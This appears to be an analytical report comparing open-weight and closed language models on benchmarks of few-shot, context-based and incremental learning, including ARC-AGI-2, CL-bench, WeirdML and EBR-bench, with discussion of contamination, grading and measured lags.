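Nobody can solve such a puzzle from the test grid alone, so a model's score is almost entirely learning gain. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that ARC Prize tested every puzzle on two to ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them solved.

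The scores ARC Prize publishes for language models come from a semi-private set of 120 puzzles. It doesn't release these puzzles, but testing a closed model means sending them to the developer's service, where they could leak. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies but says its sponsors get no privileged access to the puzzles. It keeps another 120 puzzles fully private and uses them to decide the prizes in an annual competition.

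### Open-weight and closed scores by date

ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best closed model in December 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Four months later, CAISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on the semi-private set, as part of the evaluation that put it eight months behind overall. V4 Pro solved 46% of the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63% and GPT-5.5 solved 79%. CAISI averages over puzzles differently from ARC Prize, so its scores are comparable with each other but not with ARC Prize's.

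The 33-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is close to the 34-point gap on PortBench, CAISI's secret programming test. On six science, mathematics and software tests with public questions, GPT-5.5 led by at most 7 points. V4 Pro therefore did badly on both tests that CAISI counts as held out and uncontaminated, and only one of them involves inferring a rule from examples. This suggests a general weakness on unseen questions rather than a specific weakness in few-shot learning, though two tests are limited evidence.

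Open-weight scores have risen quickly since then. The table compares some entries in ARC Prize's *Results* with the best closed score on the same date.

| Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Score | Best closed model by then | Score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 60.4% | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 32.1 |
| 31 July | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 31.1 |
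| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.9% | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 22.1 |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 13.3 |

The models in the last two rows are less certain to be open-weight than the others. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* treats Kimi K3 and V4 Flash 0731 as open-weight, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is open-weight too, but DeepSeek may not have published the weights of the October version. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes Thinking Machines' Inkling and Inkling 2 Mini as open-weight, so Inkling 2 Small probably is too. Without those two rows, the best open-weight score in the table is 72.9%.

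DeepSeek also updated V4 Pro in August, and independent evaluators found large gains over the April version, according to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*. The new version scored 61.3% in ARC Prize's testing. The test has only 120 puzzles, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's two summer models are effectively level.

The gap in points between open and closed models more than halved between July and November, but closed models had little room left to improve. The ratio of failed puzzles fell by less. Kimi K3 failed 5.3 times as many puzzles as GPT-5.6, and Inkling 2 Small failed 4.4 times as many as GPT-6.2, which scored 95.8% on 17 November. That score means only about five failed puzzles, so one or two lucky answers would change the ratio considerably.

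Open-weight models trail by more time than the shrinking gap in scores suggests. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on 9 June, and no open-weight model on the list had matched it by 20 November, so the lag at that level is more than five months. The true lag could be shorter, because the list omits Kimi K3.1 Pro and the full GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models.

The gap is between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small proprietary model, scored 61.3% in October, well below the September version of the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some open-weight models are much weaker. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, scored 49.3% on 20 November.

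### Whether ARC-AGI-2 still measures few-shot learning

Chollet and colleagues, who run the ARC test, doubted in January 2026 that its scores still meant what they used to. They had given puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as bare grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. The model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. They could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose or how much it had raised the score.

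Practice on similar puzzles helps. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, trained its system on many artificial puzzles. During the competition, the system also trained on the worked examples of each new puzzle before answering it. This training changes the weights, so it isn't learning in context. The system solved 24% of the private set. Another entry, the Tiny Recursive Model, reached 8% with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining on text. A score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore doesn't show how a system arrived at its answers.

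Long searches also make scores harder to interpret, because a system can test a possible rule on the worked examples and discard it if the result is wrong. In the simplified puzzle, it could try the quarter-turn, the slide and the reflection one after another without knowing which is likely. A company called Poetiq built a harness that makes a model propose, check and revise rules in this way. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

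Models now do much of this searching themselves. On one puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. The effort setting also matters for open-weight models. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that the model scored 46.0% at low effort, 56.0% at high effort and 61.4% at maximum effort. Even the maximum setting costs only four cents per puzzle.

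A long search still counts as few-shot learning in the sense used here, because the weights don't change and the rule comes from the prompt. But it is a different skill from recognizing a pattern immediately, and it depends on having a way to check possible answers. Someone who shows an assistant three well-written letters and asks for a fourth provides no such check. In MIR-Bench, making 2024 models write out their reasoning generally lowered their accuracy, so longer reasoning doesn't improve few-shot learning in every model or task.

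Defenders of the test can reply that every puzzle in the held-out sets has its own rule, so a model that has memorised a thousand other puzzles still has to work out the new rule from two or three examples. Practice gives the model building blocks, such as reflecting, counting and filling in shapes, which make the right rule less surprising. Put in the terms of the film review example, practice might raise the starting odds of the right rule from one in a thousand to one in ten. People have the same kind of advantage, since children acquire most of these building blocks before age four.

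This reply answers the charge of memorisation, but not the narrower complaint from Chollet and colleagues that the public and held-out puzzles are so similar that a model can prepare for the whole family. If they are right, a high score shows that a model can infer new rules of a familiar kind, but is much weaker evidence that it can infer rules of an unfamiliar kind.

When comparing open-weight and closed models, how much each model trained on similar puzzles matters more than whether it trained on any. If closed developers used more of these puzzles, some of their lead comes from practice. The gap's narrowing since July would also be partly explained by practice if open-weight developers have since caught up on it. Testers could check for this by keeping the rules but changing how the puzzles look, for example by using letters instead of digits or triangular cells instead of square ones,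 and measuring how far each model's score falls. ARC Prize made a bigger change in the successor, ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the worked examples with interactive environments.

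## Learning new knowledge from a supplied text

In an ARC puzzle, a model must infer the rule from a few pairs of grids, whereas in context learning the rules are stated in a long text such as a manual. Dou, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench in February 2026 to measure how well models learn from such texts. In their account, the text supplies the new knowledge and the model uses reasoning skills it already has.

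### How CL-bench isolates learning

CL-bench consists of 500 texts, or contexts, and 1,899 tasks about them. The experts who wrote them used three methods to keep models from already knowing the material. They invented some of it, such as a fictional country's legal system and its precedents. They altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition or the course of a historical event. They also used obscure or very recent sources, such as the manual for a newly released product. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of work.

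The average prompt is 10,400 tokens long and the longest is 65,000. Each prompt contains everything the model needs, so the model never has to search for information. Many tests of agents require both finding information and using it, so a failure could come from either. About half of the tasks come in sequences, where a later task builds on the solution to an earlier one.

For each task, the experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, which they call rubrics. GPT-5.1 checks each answer against these requirements, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. According to Tencent's *CL-bench*, the code repository for the test, GPT-5.1 grades only the final answer, not the reasoning, and an empty answer counts as a failure.

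Dou and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on a random 1,000 of the tasks without their contexts. It solved 0.9% of them, compared with 23.7% of the full set with contexts. Its learning gain is therefore about 22.8 points, nearly its whole score. They ran this check only on GPT-5.1, but it was the best performer, and the weaker models are unlikely to have known much more beforehand. This means the CL-bench score can stand in for the learning gain.

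But contexts contain instructions as well as knowledge, and removing a context removes both. A model that isn't given the required format will fail even if it already has the relevant knowledge. The 0.9% therefore shows that the tasks depend on the context, but not that every failure with the context is a failure to learn something.

### A drone delivery and an electron

One context is the software documentation of an invented drone delivery company, SkyNet Logistics. It describes functions for navigation, payload handling and safety, including one that requests the legally required permission to use the airspace. The model has to turn an operator's orders into code, using only the documented functions. If an order is unsafe, the model has to refuse and offer a safe alternative.

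The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`. The documentation contains no such function, so the model has to refuse to use it and instead write a sequence of commands that includes the airspace request, the drone's number and the destination.

Gemini 3 Pro refused as required, but its alternative left out the airspace request, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code. It also did not fill in D-998 or Sector 4. The answer met two of the four requirements, so it scored zero. That score seems fair because nobody could use the code as written. The model correctly checked one function against the documentation but failed to combine several parts of the documentation into a working plan.

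Another published example is less convincing as a test of learning, because the physics is standard even though the data was new to the model. The context lists an electron's positions at successive moments as it spirals through a magnetic field, and the task is to find the angle at which it entered. In the first interval the electron moves 6.49 units sideways for every 12.75 along the axis of the spiral, so its angle from the axis is arctan(6.49 / 12.75), or about 27.0 degrees. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed the task because its write-up didn't explain its assumption about the direction of the field or give the units of the positions.

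### Open-weight and closed scores

Dou and colleagues tested ten models through their developers' own services, with reasoning on, and averaged the results of three runs. The last column covers the tasks that require a model to discover a law in data or work within a simulated environment.

| Model | Weights | All tasks | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 23.7% | 18.1% |
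| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| o3 | Closed | 17.8% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 17.6% | 12.6% |
| HY 2.0 Thinking | Closed | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max Thinking | Closed | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Doubao 1.6 Thinking | Closed | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Open | 13.2% | 8.0% |

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking trails the best closed model, GPT-5.1, by 6.1 points. It scores higher than four closed models, including Google's flagship at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, which it leads by 1.8 points. The standard error of a difference between two of these scores is a little over one point, so the lead over Gemini could be due to chance, but the gap to GPT-5.1 is much too large for that. DeepSeek V3.2, the other open-weight model, came last.

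GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The drop was especially large on experimental data, from 31.1% to 22.2%. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often failed to follow cause and effect through long contexts and broke constraints that the text stated explicitly. Because newer models don't always score higher on this test, as they usually do on general ones, the measured gap between open and closed models depends a good deal on which closed model is used. The gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model, was half a point.

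The effort setting also affects the comparison. GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% at low effort, only 2.5 points less than at high effort. Kimi K2 gained more from reasoning than any other model, 5.7 points on average. With GPT-5.1 at low effort and Kimi K2 not reasoning, the gap between them would have been about 9 points instead of 6.

### A lag of about seven months

Applying the threshold method to these scores, in steps of 5 points, gives a lag of 204 days, or 6.7 months. OpenAI released o3, the oldest model in the table, on 16 April 2025, and it passes 5%, 10% and 15%. The first open-weight model in the table to pass these thresholds is Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. This is a single observation, because the same two models determine the lag at all three thresholds.

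GPT-5.1 was the first model to pass 20%, on 12 November 2025. Neither open-weight model in the table did, so when the paper came out in February, the lag at 20% was at least about three months and still growing.

In June 2026, LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page listed MiniMax M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, at 20.5%. Taken at face value, this score means that open-weight models reached 20% at most about seven and a half months after closed ones, close to the lag at 15%. M3 was still 3.2 points behind GPT-5.1's February score, but GPT-5.1 dates from the previous autumn, so this gap doesn't show how M3 compared with the closed models available in June.

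The M3 score is weak evidence, though. MiniMax reported it, and LLM Stats marks no CL-bench result as verified. The score is only half a point above the threshold, less than its standard error of about 0.9 points. LLM Stats also describes CL-bench as a test of coding and agent tasks, which doesn't fit the Tencent and Fudan benchmark well.

Testing older models could change the lag at 15% a lot. If OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, can solve 15% of the tasks, the lag grows to eleven months. OpenAI also released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and if that model can solve 15%, the lag shrinks to under four months. Earlier DeepSeek models are less likely to shorten it, since V3.2 still fell short of 15% in December 2025.

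### Ignoring the text and misusing it

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by fault. Some ignored relevant information in the context, and some used it wrongly, for example by applying a rule to the wrong case. The table gives the percentage of each model's failures that had each fault. The rows add up to more than 100% because an answer can have more than one fault.

| Model | Weights | Ignored context | Misused context | Wrong format |
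|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 |
| o3 | Closed | 59.7 | 65.1 | 33.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 58.8 | 65.8 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 56.3 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Open | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 |

Models with higher scores tend to ignore less of the context. Across all ten models, the correlation between the overall score and the share of failures with ignored context is −0.85. Gemini 3 Pro is the main exception, with a lower share than its score would suggest. The misuse rate is between 60% and 66% for every model and has almost no relationship with the score (a correlation of 0.17).

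These percentages understate the difference between the models, because DeepSeek V3.2 also fails more often. It ignored part of the context in 57% of all tasks, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1, and misused the context in 52%, compared with 47%. DeepSeek therefore trails mostly because it leaves information out of its answers. Kimi K2 Thinking has this problem to a lesser degree. Its errors closely resemble those of o3, the closed model with nearly the same score, so the pattern seems to depend on a model's ability rather than on whether its weights are public.

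### Finding a law and reading a long text

Most CL-bench tasks are deductive, meaning the context states the rules and the model applies them. In the discovery and simulation tasks, the model often has to infer the rules, which is closer to few-shot learning but with far more data. Models average about 12% on these tasks, compared with 17% to 19% in the other three categories.

GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, so finding a rule may not always be harder than applying one. But it solved only 16.8% of the tasks based on observational data, and most models scored below 11% on simulated environments. Contexts in this category as a whole are also the longest, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the others, so length may account for part of the difference.

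Kimi K2 Thinking trails GPT-5.1 by 5.5 points on these tasks and by 5.0 to 6.7 points in the other categories, so it shows no particular weakness in discovering rules. A moderate weakness could have gone unnoticed, though, because there were only 199 tasks and the model's results varied considerably between its three runs.

The type of text often makes more difference than the choice of model. Every model, including DeepSeek V3.2, solved at least 29% of the tasks that involve looking up and applying legal provisions, while most solved less than 15% of those with an invented mathematical system. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on legal advice, which also requires weighing evidence and identifying the parties, than on legal provisions. An open-weight model can therefore do better when applying clear rules than the best closed model does on a messy case.

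Scores also fall as the context gets longer. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% when the context exceeded 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best at that length, solving 16.2%. However, length may not explain the whole drop, because longer contexts may also contain more rules and come with harder tasks. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to add irrelevant text to the short contexts and repeat the same tasks.

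### Group chats, notes and logs

The contexts in CL-bench are mostly orderly documents. *CL-bench Life* (2026), also from Tencent and Fudan, uses material people accumulate in daily life, such as group chats, scattered notes, bank statements and fitness records. It has 405 contexts with one task each, graded the same way. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of the tasks with the contexts and 1.7% without them, so its score is again almost entirely learning gain. The ten models averaged 13.8%.

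| Model | Weights | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 16.9% |
| Hy3 preview | Probably open | 15.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | Closed | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 13.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Hosted version of an open model | 12.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Open | 9.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | 6.3% |

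The gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model is 3.6 points if Tencent's Hy3 preview counts as open-weight. Otherwise it is 6.1 points, the same as on CL-bench. The preview came out in late April and has a page on Hugging Face, so its weights were probably public. Tencent released the finished Hy3 on 6 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*) and offers its weights for download under the Apache 2.0 licence.

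With only 405 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 2 points, so Hy3 preview, Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are effectively tied. The group averages differ more clearly, at 16.1% for the five closed models and 11.4% for the other five, although a different selection of models could easily change that gap.

These results can't be used to estimate the lag sensibly, because the table has no scores for older closed models. The earliest closed model in it, Claude Opus 4.6, came out about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, so the threshold method would find that an open-weight model reached 10% first. An older closed model, such as GPT-5.1, would almost certainly have reached 10% sooner.

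The errors also differ from those on CL-bench. Models misuse the context in 76% to 84% of failures and ignore it in only 35% to 45%. Ignoring the context correlates less strongly with the overall score (−0.40) than misusing it does (−0.57), though with only ten models neither correlation is reliable. The CL-bench finding that weaker models differ mainly in overlooking more of the context may therefore apply only to orderly documents.

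In group chats, the most common error was confusing people's roles. In one task, Alice, Brenda and Clara answer users' questions about recipes and gardening. Alice set up the channel and wrote its rules, but Clara makes the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified Alice as the senior figure and Clara as her subordinate, and so got the rest of the reporting relationships wrong. People in a chat may never say who is in charge, so a model has to work it out from how they behave.

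Long contexts were less of an obstacle than on CL-bench. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each had their highest solve rate on contexts above 32,000 tokens, at 23.1% and 16.3% respectively. Newer models may handle length better, but the tasks also differ, so we can't tell from these two benchmarks alone.

Some texts contradict themselves because the facts change. OAKS, a benchmark on which researchers tested 14 models, delivers its text in pieces and changes facts along the way. In the invented card game, for example, chapter two of the rulebook might make the seven the strongest card, and an amendment in chapter five might make it the weakest. Even a model that learned the first rule perfectly will then give wrong answers unless it replaces that rule with the new one. In the group chats of CL-bench Life, models also relied on information that someone had later corrected, though they confused roles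 or speakers more often.

### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5.1, which graded the answers, might favour its own. Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max grade answers as well, and each agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. People also checked 100 of GPT-5.1's verdicts and found over 90% of them correct. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because most answers fail. Two judges who each passed 17% of answers at random would agree on 72% of them.

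Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *CL-bench Life* reports kappas of 0.71 to 0.77 between three judges from different companies, which is good agreement, though the judges still differ on some verdicts. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1's lead of 2.6 points over Claude Opus 4.5 could come from a slight bias toward its own answers when it acts as judge. That bias could not explain the order of Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro, since neither comes from OpenAI.

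The all-or-nothing criterion affects the size of the gap more than the ranking. If a model met each of 16.6 requirements independently with probability q, it would solve a share q^16.6 of the tasks. That share is 24% when q is 91.7%, about GPT-5.1's score, and 13% when q is 88.5%, about DeepSeek V3.2's. Requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows how a difference of 3 percentage points per requirement can nearly double the share of solved tasks.

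*CL-bench Life* reports that GPT-5.4 passes about 77% of the tasks instead of 19% when an answer has to meet only 60% of its requirements. The ranking of the models stays broadly the same. Low scores on these benchmarks therefore don't mean that models learn almost nothing from a text. It is also not known how well people would do. Dou and colleagues set no human baseline, because the experts who wrote the contexts already know the answers and other people may lack the background to understand the contexts.

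Formatting errors are a more serious complication. They appear in 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures on CL-bench and 38.4% of DeepSeek V3.2's, but it is unclear from these figures how often they were the only fault. If they were the only fault in all of those cases, ignoring them would raise GPT-5.1 to about 51% and DeepSeek to about 47%, cutting the gap from 10.5 points to about 4. That is implausible, given how many failures also involve ignored or misused information. On CL-bench Life, formatting errors appear in only 13.2% of GPT-5.4's failures and 15.3% of DeepSeek V3.2's, and DeepSeek is still 9.8 points behind the leader, so formatting probably explains little of its deficit.

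Tencent also has a commercial interest in the results, since its models appear in both tables. HY 2.0 can't have trained on the CL-bench tasks, because the team finished them after the model's release, and its score of 17.2% is exactly the average. The concern is greater for Hy3 preview, which came fourth on CL-bench Life. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* describes both benchmarks as based on the company's business scenarios, and a model trained for that business might do well on them without having seen any of the tasks. Independent results would help, but Epoch AI takes the CL-bench scores it publishes from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

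Anyone has been able to download the CL-bench tasks and their grading requirements since February, so any later model, including MiniMax M3, may have been trained on them, deliberately or not. Repeating the test without the contexts would be an easy way to check. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of the tasks that way, so a newer model that solved 5% or 10% would very likely have seen some of them in training.

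## Improving over repeated attempts

A manual or a set of worked examples gives a model all its information at once. In incremental learning, the model gets information over several attempts, and it has learned if its later attempts go better than they would have without memory of the earlier ones.

### Slope and starting score

Let s_k be a system's score on attempt k when it keeps its memory, and w_k the same system's score on that attempt when someone has wiped its memory beforehand. The learning gain on attempt k is

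g_k = s_k − w_k

and the slope is the amount by which this gain grows per attempt. If all attempts are equally hard, w_k stays level and the slope is simply the rise in the score. If the attempts get harder, even a flat score can conceal learning, because the score would have fallen without the memory.

Suppose two models play ten rounds of the invented card game. With its memory wiped, the closed model scores 70% in every round and the open-weight model 40%. With their memories intact, they score as follows:

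| Round | Closed model | Open-weight model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| 4 | 72% | 46% | 26 |
| 7 | 74% | 52% | 22 |
| 10 | 76% | 58% | 18 |

The closed model wins every round and averages 24 points higher, but it improves by only 6 points while the open-weight model improves by 18. The open-weight model also gains a larger share of the points still available to it (18 of 60, against 6 of 30). If each model kept improving at its current rate, their scores would be equal around round 24. A test that reports only the average or the final score would not show that the open-weight model improves three times as fast.

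Luck can also look like learning, because many tests count the best attempt so far. Take a player with no memory whose score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60. Its best score after n attempts averages

40 + 20 × n / (n + 1)

which is 50 after one attempt, 56.7 after five and 58.2 after ten. The curve rises by 8 points although the player has learned nothing.

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks, measured how much of such a rise comes from experience rather than from having more tries. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks for twelve hours each, once continuously and once as six separate two-hour attempts with everything wiped in between. The continuous runs averaged a score of 43.0, and the best of the six separate attempts averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is what Opus 4.8 gained from experience.

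### Five submissions to a machine-learning problem

*WeirdML* gives models several tries at each of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one problem, the model receives sets of 512 points. Some points outline a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to name the shape from 1,000 examples. In another problem, the program has to predict the result of a beginners' chess game from the list of moves. Half the time the last move is missing, so the program can't rely on who moved last.

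The model submits code that may run for up to two minutes on a single graphics card. It then gets back the program's output and its accuracy on the test data, and uses them to write a better version. It can submit five versions, with four rounds of feedback, and the best one counts.

A WeirdML score therefore combines the quality of the first program, learning from feedback and the luck of having five tries. The benchmark's website also plots the best accuracy so far after each submission for five models, but that figure can never fall and may rise through luck alone. To isolate the learning, the developer would have to compare these results with those from five submissions written without feedback.

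In 2025, WeirdML's developer compared open-weight and closed models on the benchmark. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek's R1 did not match o1-preview. An updated R1 came closer in May 2025, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly equalled DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched its score.

Open-weight models did unusually badly on WeirdML, given that R1 had crossed some of o1-preview's thresholds on other benchmarks. They may have started with worse programs and then improved just as quickly, so the result does not show that they were slow to learn from feedback. The comparison is also more than a year old, and much stronger models have since replaced every model in it.

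*Agentic WeirdML* reports newer results for two closed models, using a different harness. The model can explore the training data and test ideas in a sandbox before each of five submissions, instead of submitting code blind. With this harness, GPT-5.5 improved from 84.9% to 88.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 76.4% to 87.9%. The models rarely beat the best known score on a problem, but they came close to it much more reliably.

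The 8.5-point gap between the two models almost disappeared in the new harness, partly because scores had little room left to rise. The best scores any model has achieved on the 17 problems average 92.3%. Even so, a weaker model can catch up considerably when it has more chances to test its work. Open-weight models might benefit too. If so, a comparison that gives every model only five blind submissions could exaggerate how far they trail.

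### A board game that models could not learn in July

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test directly whether models improve over repeated attempts. A model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a ranger explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, and it consists mostly of cards, so poor spatial reasoning is not much of a handicap. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play the part that Epoch uses. The model gets the rules, a card database and a map, and it can take notes. It needs the notes because the record of its games soon becomes too long for the prompt, and software then replaces the record with a summary, which is called compaction.

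In Epoch AI's launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game 10 or 30 times and were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat even over 30 playthroughs, far below the expert score of 20 out of 21 objectives, which at the time was based on one experienced player's recollections. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, but only because their scores started higher.

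The models kept making the same tactical mistakes, chasing objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were damaging them. Damage in the game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and plays about 15 rounds in a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and played fewer than 8 rounds, while random play takes 3.5 and lasts about 5.

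The models also explored very little. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice as many objectives as the weakest. Epoch sorts the possible decks into 32 types. The models could have tried many of these types in the 80% of playthroughs that were free for practice, but each used one type for at least half of its practice games. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter or a fifth as many decks as the older Opus 4.1.

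Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, and they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. A later guide, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to take, helped them more. So the models could use knowledge about the game that they had failed to discover for themselves. A model can evidently be good at learning from information it is given (context learning) but poor at learning from its own attempts (incremental learning).

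Closed models did not improve over repeated attempts in July, so there was no improvement for open-weight models to trail. If an open-weight model had also played 30 games without improving, but at a lower score, the gap would have been entirely in how well the models played, not in how much they improved.

### What changed by October

Later that month, Epoch introduced a learning score with a proper comparison. In the main run, a model plays ten times, and the better score from its last two playthroughs counts. In the comparison run, it plays only twice, is told that both playthroughs count, and again the better score counts. Both results are the best of two, so luck affects them equally, and the difference between them is due to the eight practice playthroughs.

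At first these learning scores were either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with practice than without it in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch attributes the change to better notes. So the July finding that models don't learn from practice was out of date within about three months, at least for the best closed models. Epoch names only closed models in its account of these experiments, so it is unclear whether open-weight models have improved in the same way.

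The amount of text a model may keep before compaction affects its score about as much as practice does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised its record at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the prompt was nearly full. That is 2.8 objectives, as much as most models gained from eight practice games. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the 250,000-token limit. A single setting for all models would therefore favour some of them, and nobody can tell in advance which setting suits a new open-weight model.

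Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, argued that the setup made learning harder than necessary. Models filled their notes with anecdotes and unresolved contradictions, so the auditors suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for a test of complete systems, but a low learning score could then reflect poor note-taking rather than an inability to learn from good notes.

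GPT-6 Astra completed every objective in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's reports on the benchmark. The best of the human players Epoch tested over the summer had used the card too. Epoch banned it because it lets a player skip most of the tactics the game is supposed to test. Finding such a card is arguably a good example of learning from experience, but a player needs to find it only once, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the player has learned the rest of the game.

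### Hidden structure and the choice of memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models in six domains: fixing software, querying databases, monitoring radio signals, forecasting the spread of disease, forecasting sales and playing poker. In each domain the model works through a series of problems that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. A model that discovers the structure early should do better on later problems.

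In the database task, the model answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with deliberately obscure table and column names. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The model may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused, so an answer earns 0.8 after 3 queries and 0.2 after 12. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so the model has to replace facts it has already learned, as in OAKS.

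In the radio task, the model looks at 90 scans of a frequency band and reports which parts of it are in use. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, so the model will miss many of them unless it also uses earlier scans.

To measure learning, Asawa and colleagues run each system a second time with its memory wiped before every problem. The normalised gain is

(average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

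which is the learning gain as a share of the possible gain. They also report a level, on a scale where 0% is GPT-5.4's score without memory and 100% is the maximum. A negative level is therefore worse than GPT-5.4 with no memory at all. All the models they tested are closed:

| Memory design | Model | Level | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% |
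| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
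| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% |

"Full history" means the prompt contains everything that has happened so far. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes and receives them again at the next step. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after every problem. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, summarise a conversation when it becomes too long.

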